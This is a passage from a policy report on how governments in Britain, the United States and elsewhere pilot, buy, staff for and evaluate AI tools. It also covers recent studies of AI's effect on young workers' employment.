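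Anex-Ries replied to OPM that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool and only requires sensible precautions. OPM made almost the same point in its memo, reminding agencies that the label "is not a prohibition on adoption". They disagree mostly about how much work the label should involve. For a small agency whose chief AI officer has another full-time job and no budget for the role, seven practices may be enough to stop a worthwhile project. OMB already allows agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and it could go further by paying for shared tests of tools that many agencies buy. It could also ask agencies to record the staff hours each safeguard takes, to show which safeguards cause delays and which take little enough time to keep.

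## Moving AI from pilots into public services

An AI tool can meet the safeguards for government use without being worth having. In 2023 and 2024, 35 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey used AI somewhere in government, most often for internal work such as sorting documents, but far fewer could show what they had gained from it.

Most advisers recommend that governments look for tasks where AI might help, try a tool on a small scale, measure the result, then expand its use or drop it. They also recommend buying through shared contracts and fixing poor data and old computer systems that would get in the way.

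### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Clifford called his version of this procedure for the UK Government "Scan, Pilot, Scale". During the scan, an AI lead for each of the government's main policy goals looks for problems that AI might solve, and officials meet suppliers to learn what products are coming. Departments then pilot the most promising ideas by quickly building or buying a prototype, evaluating it and publishing the results. Clifford wanted the paperwork to increase with the money at stake, so that a small pilot would need little approval compared with a national contract. Successful pilots would get central funding, shared infrastructure and national tenders, so that each hospital or council wouldn't have to start from scratch.

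None of Clifford's 12 recommendations on the three steps specifies what a pilot has to achieve or when a department should end it. One of his examples, chest X-rays, illustrates what officials would need to know before moving on from each step.

| Step | Question to settle | Evidence needed for AI that reads chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Is there a problem that AI could solve? | Waiting times for each stage of care, showing that unread scans hold patients up |
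| Pilot | Does the tool improve on current practice? | Cancers found, cancers missed and false alarms with and without AI, along with time to diagnosis and full cost |
| Scale | Does the benefit last in other places? | The same measures at hospitals with different scanners and patients, and a result agreed in advance that would halt the rollout |

Departments may want to rush the scanning stage because it produces nothing to show a minister. But if patients are mainly waiting for a follow-up scan or a specialist appointment, a tool that reads their X-rays faster may not get anyone treated sooner, however accurate it is.

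Collecting this evidence takes time, but Clifford wanted departments to "move fast and learn things". As with safeguards, departments can ask for less evidence when a tool is low-risk, especially if it would be easy to withdraw.

### What Britain has rolled out

In its January 2026 progress update, the UK Government reported that AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The AI Diagnostic Fund paid for the tools, allocating £21 million to 12 imaging networks that cover 66 hospital trusts. Ministers wrote that the tools were speeding up diagnosis and improving care, but their X-ray figures counted scans and did not show whether cancers were found earlier or waiting times fell. They also credited AI with halving treatment time for stroke patients. That is the right kind of measure because it tracks a benefit to patients, but the update did not give the comparison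 behind it.

Other showcase projects were at an earlier stage. Minute, which writes up meetings, had 1,000 users in 22 local authorities. Extract, which turns planning documents into usable data, was due to reach all councils by spring 2026. The government was preparing school trials of AI tutoring tools that could eventually support up to 450,000 disadvantaged children.

A fourth project was a tool to help planners decide applications, which ministers hoped would initially halve the processing time for the simplest ones. They invited bids in November 2025 and aimed for regional trials by May 2026, so that the tool would be ready for national use in 2027. Setting a date for national use before the trials begin helps to keep suppliers and officials moving, but it also makes it awkward for anyone to report that the trials went badly.

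The government has put parts of Clifford's procedure in place. The Incubator for AI, a team that builds tools for the public sector, now has a scanning function that gives companies a single point of contact. New "accelerator tenders" are meant to produce regional-scale products within six months. Both should lead to more pilots, which makes it more important to tell the good ones from the bad.

### How much time does an AI assistant save?

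Much of the British evidence on savings concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and meetings. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations received the assistant, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the trial had no formal comparison group, so the figure depends on users' own estimates of how long their work would otherwise have taken.

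The Department for Work and Pensions evaluated its own part of the trial more carefully (DWP, 2026). Between October 2024 and March 2025 it gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff. It then surveyed them and a sample of staff in similar grades and business areas who had no licence. It compared the answers of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

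Before any adjustment, the estimated saving was 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health raised it only to 11 or 12 minutes. When the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI, it rose to 19 minutes, which became the headline figure. They reasoned that people more interested in AI tend to spend longer on these tasks, so a simple comparison would understate the saving.

The analysts chose this adjustment before they collected the data, so they can't have picked it to make the result look better. But they asked people about their interest in AI only after those people had used Copilot for months, which may have changed that interest. If it did, the adjustment could introduce an error instead of removing one.

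It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. DWP described it as a daily saving across the eight tasks, but it is the average of DWP's estimates for the individual tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users thought they had saved more than an hour.

DWP acknowledged other weaknesses. Staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through a manager or a colleague's nomination, so the users were probably keener than average. The department had no measurements from before the trial, and every outcome was self-reported. Some users may have given generous answers because they hoped to keep their licences.

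A lottery for the licences would have dealt with much of the first problem. The Department for Business and Trade came closer to this in its own pilot by assigning about 30% of 1,000 licences at random, but it did not survey a large group of non-users for comparison. According to the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 32% of participants completed a diary of how they had used the tool. The analysts counted as a loss any time spent on outputs that nobody used or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, which cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6.

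The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users work. The Copilot users summarised reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes compared with almost 42 for non-users. But their data analysis in Excel was worse and took 25 minutes instead of about 20. With so few participants, these results are weak evidence, but they suggest that an average time saving can hide tasks that staff would do better without the tool.

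A finance ministry can't work out how much money it will save from an estimate of time saved alone, even an accurate one. If all 3,549 DWP users saved 19 minutes a day, they would save about 1,120 hours a day in total, equivalent to roughly 150 full-time staff. At 10 minutes each, the saving would be equivalent to about 80 staff. The department would save on salaries only if it then employed fewer people or avoided hiring more. Otherwise, the benefit has to come from more or better work.

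In DWP's survey, 89% of the users who answered the question said they had used the time saved for other work tasks. The evaluation did not measure whether the department produced more as a result. It also could not show an effect on front-line service, because Jobcentre and other operational staff were not in the trial. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

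Few other governments have done this much. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey reported measuring or forecasting the financial or other impact of any government use of AI, and only four had measured the effect across a whole area of government, such as health or education. Yet half of the 36 said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings, so some of them must have relied on suppliers' claims, other countries' results or general expectations.

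Some uses of AI are easier to measure because the agency already records how long the work takes. Brazil's Alice system checks public purchases for signs of fraud and error. It analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and prompted 203 audits, and the OECD reports that it helped cut audit processing from 400 days to 8. That figure measures the service rather than users' impressions, but someone would still have to check that the faster audits were as thorough.

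### Old systems and unknown costs

A pilot can often run on a clean copy of the data, but a national service usually has to work with live records. Many of these are held in legacy systems, meaning old software that is expensive to maintain and hard to connect to anything new. The Public Accounts Committee found that 21 of the British government's 72 "high-risk" legacy systems still lacked the money for an upgrade, according to the IET's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech*.

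Records held in different places may not match either. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, pointed out in *Managing digital identity* that British public services use different identifiers for the same people. An AI tool that draws on several services therefore needs a reliable way to link their records, or it may combine two people's histories.

Replacing old systems doesn't guarantee that the new ones will work together. The government is moving departments' finance, personnel and payroll work onto shared online platforms, which it expects to save about £1 billion over their lifetime. The NAO warned that the programme still faced funding pressures, doubts about departments' commitment and problems connecting to other government systems (Horton, 2026, *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits*). Many older systems are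 also still with their original suppliers, who face few competitors for the upgrade work (Government Transformation, *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement*). A department that wants to connect an AI tool to one of these systems may have little bargaining power over the price.

Departments also often don't know what their services cost to run. The NAO said this could prevent them from reaching their savings targets (PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025)). The Public Accounts Committee wanted the Treasury and the government's finance profession to set out how departments must start recording these costs within six months. It blamed part of the problem on legacy systems, which add to costs and make the figures harder to collect (UK Parliament's *Government services*). A department can't work out how much AI has saved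 if it doesn't know what the service cost before.

Governments can start using AI before they have fixed all their old systems and data. They can introduce a tool that writes up meetings, for example, without giving it access to the benefits database. If a tool helps decide claims, it does need that access, and the estimate that ministers see before the pilot should include the cost of connecting it and cleaning the data, because this could be more than the price of the AI. The UK Government has put more than £100 million into a National Data Library and published guidelines on preparing official datasets for AI. These should help researchers and companies, but they will not upgrade an old claims system.

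### Buying AI through shared contracts

The United States has focused on making AI easier for agencies to buy and try. In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, launched a strategy called OneGov to negotiate with technology suppliers for all agencies. That August it reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also opened USAi, a free platform where agencies can test chatbots and tools for coding and summarising without building their own infrastructure. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*. Like the British X-ray figures, this count doesn't measure what people have achieved with the tools.

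Shared contracts can save a lot of time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. By then the product may be obsolete. A shared platform also lets the government compare models and choose how to pay. GSA tests whether new versions justify their often much higher prices, and it chose to pay for USAi by usage because it expected most employees to use it lightly.

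Agencies give up some control in return for this speed. To meet its deadlines, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to acquire an AI tool that would help communities plan for disasters. The contract's terms did not allow FEMA to require further testing after the award, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In another purchase, FEMA had not obtained the data rights it needed to share an AI system's assessments of disaster damage with state governments. A central buyer could write such terms into every contract, but only if agencies report which ones they turned out to need.

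The US Government Accountability Office examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). It found that the four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget had told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to share such lessons through an online repository that GSA would develop. None of the four had a policy requiring officials to record them. Thirteen purchases are too few to represent all federal buying, but the lack of a policy affected every AI purchase the four agencies made.

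One of the purchases was a system to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired it in January 2023, before it went into full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Stopping was a sensible use of a pilot, but officials did not document what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Similarly, FEMA kept no record of telling a supplier that its damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling.

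The first contracts for Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial imagery, lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. Officials later added performance measures and gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to a larger purchase. Other agencies could have copied both practices, but officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

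The four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. That month GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed any action, though some may have been under way. British auditors are further behind on this subject. In May 2026 the NAO published a good practice guide for organisations using AI, but its study of innovation in government procurement is not due until spring 2027, according to its *Cross-government* list of work.

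## Hiring AI specialists and training civil servants

An agency that buys an AI system still needs staff who can write the contract terms, run the tests, complete the impact assessment and notice when the model gets worse. For ten years, advisers have been telling governments to hire and train such people. The American government began to do so in 2023, lost far more technologists in 2025 than its hiring drive had brought in, and is now recruiting again.

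### Ten-year-old advice

Three of the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 recommendations were about staffing. Agencies should make sure that employee training programmes "include relevant AI opportunities". They should draw on technical expertise "at the senior level" when they regulate products that contain AI, and use "the full range of personnel assignment and exchange models" to bring in people who know the technology. One such model, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act programme, lets an agency borrow a specialist from a university or a state government for a fixed period, or lend one of its own. The council hoped that officials lent to universities as teachers would persuade some students to work for the government.

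Later advice also called for a named official responsible for AI in each agency and a plan for how civil service jobs will change. Naming the officials was easy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a series of management and staffing requirements, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the responsible bodies had fully implemented all 13 of those it checked, which were due by March 2024. Two of the 13 were to organise a task force on AI talent and to set up a White House council on AI, neither of which requires recruiting anyone from outside government.

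Naming a chief AI officer gives the public and the president's budget office someone to hold responsible, but it adds no working hours if the officer already has another job, as almost nine in ten did in 2024.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force led a hiring campaign called the AI Talent Surge. In the month after Biden's order, applications to the campaign's technology hiring programmes rose by an average of 288%, according to the task force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. By April 2024 agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI and related roles, and they planned to hire over 500 more in the 2025 financial year (Nextgov/FCW, *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going*, 2024). After about a year the campaign had brought in more than 250 people (OPM, 2024).

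Some of the recruits came through fellowships. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and leads to a permanent federal job. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme places senior technologists from companies in an agency for one year. Government Executive (2024) reported that the two programmes were expected to bring in 114 people in 2024, about three-quarters of them to work on AI.

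These were small numbers for a government with more than two million civilian employees. NSF, the federal research funder, estimated that agencies would need to hire 730 to 1,100 new AI workers in 2028 if the federal AI workforce grew by 17.6% over five years, and 2,300 to 3,400 if it doubled. Even the lower range is about three to four times the number hired in the surge's first year.

### The cuts of 2025

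After taking office, the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. Nearly 378,000 employees left between December 2024 and January 2026, most of them voluntarily, while agencies hired about 127,000, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reported that more than 19,500 of those who left in 2025 worked in technology, data or telecommunications. That group is much wider than AI specialists, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 250 surge recruits, but AI projects also depend on database managers and network engineers.

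The effects of the cuts on AI work are best documented at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS's research and analytics group had lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI. A separate team under the chief technology officer was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May it had lost half its staff and two support contracts, and it paused or suspended its work on 10 of the 11.

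Several of the AI experts had to leave because they were still on probation, the period after hiring when a federal employee is easiest to dismiss. Cuts that start with probationary employees fall first on the people a hiring drive has just recruited. The IRS later offered some of its staff their jobs back, but others had already found work elsewhere. The agency could not easily replace them, because an indefinite hiring freeze stopped it from using a special authority to hire data scientists quickly, and a government-wide rule allowed only one new employee for every four who left.

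The cuts weakened safeguards as well as projects. The IRS team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and suspended its quality checks on the agency's AI inventory. GAO then found at least one problem in 62 of the inventory's entries. The inventory gave no expected benefit for more than a quarter of the listed uses.

Staff who don't work on AI can matter as much as AI specialists. One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because the programme might no longer have anyone to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data on which returns are wrong, and the agency needs that data to retrain its models when tax law changes.

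### Tech Force and the AI Corps

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force, which hires early-career technologists for two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported that OPM assesses the applicants itself and gives agencies a shared list to choose from, and that it intends to repeat this process each year. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wanted a first cohort of 1,000, possibly by the end of March 2026.

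By May the scheme had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work. "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time," Kupor said in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 had started by June, and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If that pace holds, the scheme will reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year late. But the 500 already at work are twice as many as the Talent Surge hired in its first year.

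The delay has occurred despite interest from technologists. Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project said at a conference in November that about 11,000 had told her organisation they were interested in government work. She judges an agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months, because many take other jobs while waiting for security checks (MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*). Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also complained about slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and his employer temporarily placed him on leave for it. OPM may also lack the staff to run the scheme. HR Dive reported that the agency lost 35% of its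 workforce between the end of 2024 and March 2026.

The two-year limit restricts how many engineers the scheme can supply. If OPM hired 1,000 every year and all of them stayed for the full term, agencies would have about 2,000 at any one time. Replacing all 19,500 departed technology staff this way would take almost 10,000 recruits a year. After losing some 7,600 IT employees, the Defense Department began a campaign called War Force to recruit hundreds of software engineers, also for up to two years, on salaries starting at $125,776 (Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026)).

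Tech Force also departs from the 2016 advice on seniority. A capable graduate can build a useful tool in two years, but is in a weak position to tell a department's leaders that a system they have announced doesn't work. OPM plans to bring in some managers from industry, though, and in May it expected the first to start soon.

*Building the Future* (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy, sets a more modest goal of an "AI Corps" of at least 10 experts, hired directly or found through fellowships. They are supposed to lead work on products, data science, models, standards and staff training. The department has more than 400,000 employees, and this spring it had 90 high-impact AI systems in use, or nine for each of 10 experts, in addition to its other projects. In July 2026, GovCIO Media still described the corps as something the department would "eventually" have.

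### Planning for changes within the civil service

Few agencies have worked out how AI will change their employees' jobs. The Department of Veterans Affairs expects software to be able to do many routine computer tasks, including summarising documents and answering simple enquiries, within a few years, but its strategy does not estimate how many posts this will affect. The IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed. Its workforce planners told GAO that they were waiting for the agency and its parent department to finish their strategic plans. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendation that it identify its skills gaps and write an AI workforce plan.

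OPM has since told every agency to do something similar. Under guidance issued in July 2026, agencies had to submit staffing plans for the 2027 financial year by 30 September, including hiring plans for AI and other technical roles and an account of where technology changes the number and type of posts they need. They must report progress every quarter. At least 33% of external hires should be early in their careers, and at least 60% of competitive external hires should come from shared lists of candidates, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Neither of these numerical targets requires agencies to hire AI specialists.

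### Britain's target and its company-funded fellows

In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, promised that one in ten civil servants would work in digital and technology roles within five years, and that 2,000 apprentices would help to fill them. A department could easily meet this target without adding any technical staff. If it had 800 digital staff among 10,000, it could reach one in ten by replacing 200 other staff with technologists, but also by cutting 2,000 other posts or relabelling some existing jobs.

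The civil service was already struggling to fill digital and data posts. The Public Accounts Committee reported in the same month that about half of those advertised in the civil service's 2024 recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled. A year earlier, the NAO had found that 70% of the public bodies it surveyed saw a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI.

Pay is part of the problem. Matt Clifford proposed paying specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate. At that minimum, someone who could earn £120,000 at a company would earn £90,000 in government. He presumably expected interesting work to make up the difference. In the United States, Anastasoff similarly disputes that pay alone keeps experienced technologists away. This argument is weaker for someone with a mortgage and a rival offer than for someone choosing a first job, and it fails if the work is dull.

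The British government has also let technology companies pay for some of its AI specialists and training. In July 2025 it announced a fellowship that would place AI engineers in government for a year to build open-source tools, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. In the same month Google agreed to help train up to 100,000 public servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. These offers save public money, but both companies sell or publish AI products that the government might adopt. Meta has an interest in wider use of open models, including its own. An honest fellow may still build a tool on the funder's model because they know it best, and the department may then find it expensive to switch.

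America has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 29 companies that OPM named as Tech Force's first partners include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, all of which sell to the government or would like to. According to FedScoop's *Tech Force*, the partners will train the recruits and lend some of their own workers for temporary government posts. A recruit who hopes to work for one of these companies after two years has a reason to evaluate its product leniently.

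Governments can accept the help and reduce the risk by choosing the projects themselves, publishing who pays for each placement, and keeping borrowed staff away from decisions about their employer or funder. A waiting period before someone joins a supplier they have assessed would be more effective, but it would make short placements less attractive to the people they are meant for.

### What European auditors found

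The shortage extends well beyond Britain and America. Twelve national audit offices compared their governments' readiness for AI in the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint project of the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI). Nine of the twelve countries reported a shortage of AI experts in industry, and the other three did not answer, although the headline finding was that every country reported a shortage. Seven of the nine also reported a shortage of academic AI researchers. A government that hires from the same labour market as industry is likely to be short of experts too.

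| How governments try to close the skills gap | Share of the nine that responded |
|---|---|
| Training: courses, civil-service programmes, matching training to roles | 78% |
| Support: AI centres, expert networks, partnerships with universities and industry | 56% |
| Recruitment and retention: hiring specialists, better conditions, more attractive IT jobs | 33% |

In answer to a separate question, 60% said that their government directs staff to further training in AI. No whole number out of nine gives 60%, so the percentage may be based on a different total. The auditors were more worried about the bottom row. A government that trains people and then loses them has to rely on outside suppliers to run its systems, and perhaps to check them. The auditors recommended shared standards for what each role needs to know, and better pay and conditions for the staff who oversee AI.

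Governments probably favour training because it is the easiest to start. A ministry can buy a course from its existing budget, but usually needs the finance ministry's agreement to change pay scales.

### Hiring, borrowing, training or contracting out

| Route | Speed | Cost to the government | Independence | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire permanent staff | Slow, because of assessments and security checks | Salaries for years, in competition with companies | Strong | Potentially long, but new staff are vulnerable to cuts |
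| Borrow through fellowships or secondments | Tech Force took about five months to start its first ten | Low if a company or university pays | Weak if the lender is also a supplier | Ends after a year or two by design |
| Train existing staff | Weeks for basic use, much longer for specialist skills | Fees and working time | Strong, unless a supplier writes the course | Good at first, though new skills make it easier to leave |
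| Contract out | Quick under an existing contract, up to two years for a new one | Fees, plus staff to manage the supplier | Weak if the supplier also judges its own work | Knowledge leaves when the contract ends |

The experience of the IRS suggests that agencies still need in-house experts when they contract out AI work. About 80% of its AI uses involved some contracting, and its procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. When officials in Washington asked the agency's research group to justify individual contracts, the group struggled to answer some questions because the people who knew the technical details had left. The agency also cancelled a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it, although users valued the tool's glossary of tax terms.

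It makes sense for most agencies to start with a small permanent team that has enough authority to reject a bad system. Borrowed engineers and contractors can then do much of the building, and the team can brief them and maintain the product after they leave. Agencies that rely on two-year recruits without such a team will have to relearn the same lessons each time the recruits leave.

### Courses taken and skills gained

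Most governments measure training by counting who has taken part. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to give a course on generative AI to all employees who work at a computer, and it reports that more than 100,000 have started using its internal chatbot. It also sends trainers to hospitals to work alongside clinicians for a day, holds office hours and publishes a weekly newsletter of practical tips, its acting chief AI officer said in MeriTalk's *VA AI Chief*. People probably learn more by working on real tasks than by watching a recorded lecture. But counts of attendance or chatbot accounts do not show whether employees can spot an invented citation or judge when a tool is unsuitable.

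EUROSAI's figures have the same limitation, because they count governments that offer training. Direct evidence on skills is scarce. The closest comes from the observed tasks in the British business department's Copilot trial, but these involved only 11 people and there was no test of what they could do before the trial, so the results can't show what anyone learned.

The National Science and Technology Council's report ten years ago described a better model, in which evaluators measured what people could do after training. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had sponsored software that taught navy recruits to run computer systems. In written tests and on real problems, the recruits frequently outperformed navy experts with seven to ten years of experience. However, the subject was IT administration, and the software was expensive to develop.

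Agencies could test AI training in much the same way. Before the course and again six months later, they could give staff a set of realistic tasks, such as finding the errors in an AI-written summary of a case file. They could then compare the results with those of colleagues still waiting for a place. OPM already requires agencies to use a validated technical assessment, or an approved alternative, for every external hire. It could extend that requirement to people who move into AI roles after internal training. The IRS would be a good place to start, because its hiring freeze left training as its main way to rebuild, and GAO expects training to close only some of the gaps.

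## Planning for changes in employment

Training is also the main help that governments now offer to workers outside the civil service whose jobs AI may take over. The first detailed American advice on the subject, from 2016, also covered income support at length for people who lost their jobs. The newer plans contain little about income support and hardly anything about how to respond to very large job losses.

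### From safety nets to AI skills

In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the follow-on study that the National Science and Technology Council had requested. The report said it was hard to predict which jobs would go first, and researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9% to 47%. But shrinking and closing businesses were already eliminating about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses were adding slightly more. The report said the economy could handle change on that scale, depending on how fast it came and whether it hit occupations that people find hard to leave.

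The officials wanted to spend more on training and benefits. The main federal job-training programme had about $3 billion and trained some 175,000 people a year. Raising its budget to $18 billion would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy and pay to train another 2.5 million people a year at $6,000 each. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance, and the officials wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of it, with up to 52 more weeks where unemployment was high or jobs were disappearing quickly. They also backed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker took a lower-paid job. Experienced workers who had to start again earned at least 10% less on average, and those with more than 20 years' experience in their old job earned nearly a quarter less.

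| Task | Advice of December 2016 | American, British and Canadian plans of 2025 and 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Collect data on trainees' later jobs and earnings | A research hub (US), a Future of Work Unit (UK), a statistics programme (Canada) | British unit established; American hub apparently not yet running |
| Train | Six times the federal money, more apprenticeships | AI literacy, short courses, apprenticeships, work placements | US: guidance, a portal and about $50 million in grants. UK: over 1 million courses by January. Canada: up to 90,000 jobs and placements promised |
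| Cushion incomes | Longer unemployment insurance, wage insurance | Little or nothing comparable | No new scheme under these plans |
| Plan for large-scale job loss | One paragraph of options | Scenario planning (US), advice on when to act (UK) | No published plan with triggers and costs |

America's AI Action Plan gave most of the work on employment to the Labor Department. By August 2026 the department had issued an AI literacy framework, opened an apprenticeship portal and announced about $50 million in Rapid Reskill grants, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The centre found much less evidence that anyone had trained workers as a result. In April the department also agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on a scheme to spread AI training, with proposed funding of up to $224 million for up to 56 state and territory hubs (Digital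 Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*). Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said in August that the country had 530,000 active registered apprentices, about half of President Trump's goal, but many of them are learning trades that have little to do with AI.

The British government wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. It reported that it and its industry partners had delivered more than a million free courses by January 2026. It also set up a Future of Work Unit, backed by a panel of experts from business and trade unions, to study AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers on when to introduce new policies. Andy Burnham broke up the unit's parent department in July.

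Canada's government has concentrated more on young people. It promised up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements by 2031, half of them through student work placements and summer jobs. It also promised entry-level AI training for a million post-secondary students. Its plans for mid-career workers were vaguer. It will "assess" existing training with the aim of expanding employer-led courses.

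### The American research hub

In its plan, the White House also told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub. According to a department news release, the hub's work would include recurring analysis and scenario planning. The Census Bureau and the government's two main economic statistics agencies would help run it. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told FedScoop that the hub's data portal would open to the public in "the coming months".

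The US Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub does not seem to have opened. On the hub's web page, the department still writes that the hub "will be" a research laboratory. It lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights, including LinkedIn, Walmart and OpenAI, but the hub does not appear to have published any analysis.

In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Sonderling says the department needs these partners because "the government does not have the data". Response rates to official employment surveys have fallen sharply, and companies' own records might show a change in hiring months earlier. However, several of the partners sell AI, and a company that shares data voluntarily can choose what to share. Sonderling doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. He has promised to make the findings public, which should help outsiders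 check them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also plans to start its own survey of AI use in January 2027.

### What recent studies found

Economists outside the hub have already produced useful figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups according to how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models.

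The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

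The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap in young people's employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people, not because more are leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising.

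Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 8% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Hires of all kinds fell by 22% in the exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed, so firms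 had not simply switched to temporary contracts (Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*).

Young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often. A firm that used to hire 30 young people a year and lose 30 would now hire about 22 and lose about 23, so its headcount would barely change. This fits the researchers' survey of about 6,000 firms. Hiring of young people was weaker at the nearly 600 firms that used AI heavily, but total employment at those firms showed no statistically significant fall relative to the others. The researchers asked about AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they could not conclude that AI had caused it.

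Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

### Why the studies disagree

The American and French studies are easy to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people in jobs, while Bergeaud and colleagues counted new contracts, which change sooner. French law also makes it harder to end a permanent contract, so French firms have more reason to adjust by not replacing people who leave. Both teams found that AI's possible effects were concentrated among young workers and that total employment was holding up.

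The Canadian result raises a harder problem, because if young people are also struggling to find work that AI can't do, AI can't be the only cause. Another may be a weak economy. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes the effect of a weak economy only if that effect is the same in both. Software firms, for example, may have cut back more than hospitals when borrowing became expensive. An exposure score also measures what AI could do in an occupation, not how much employers use it.

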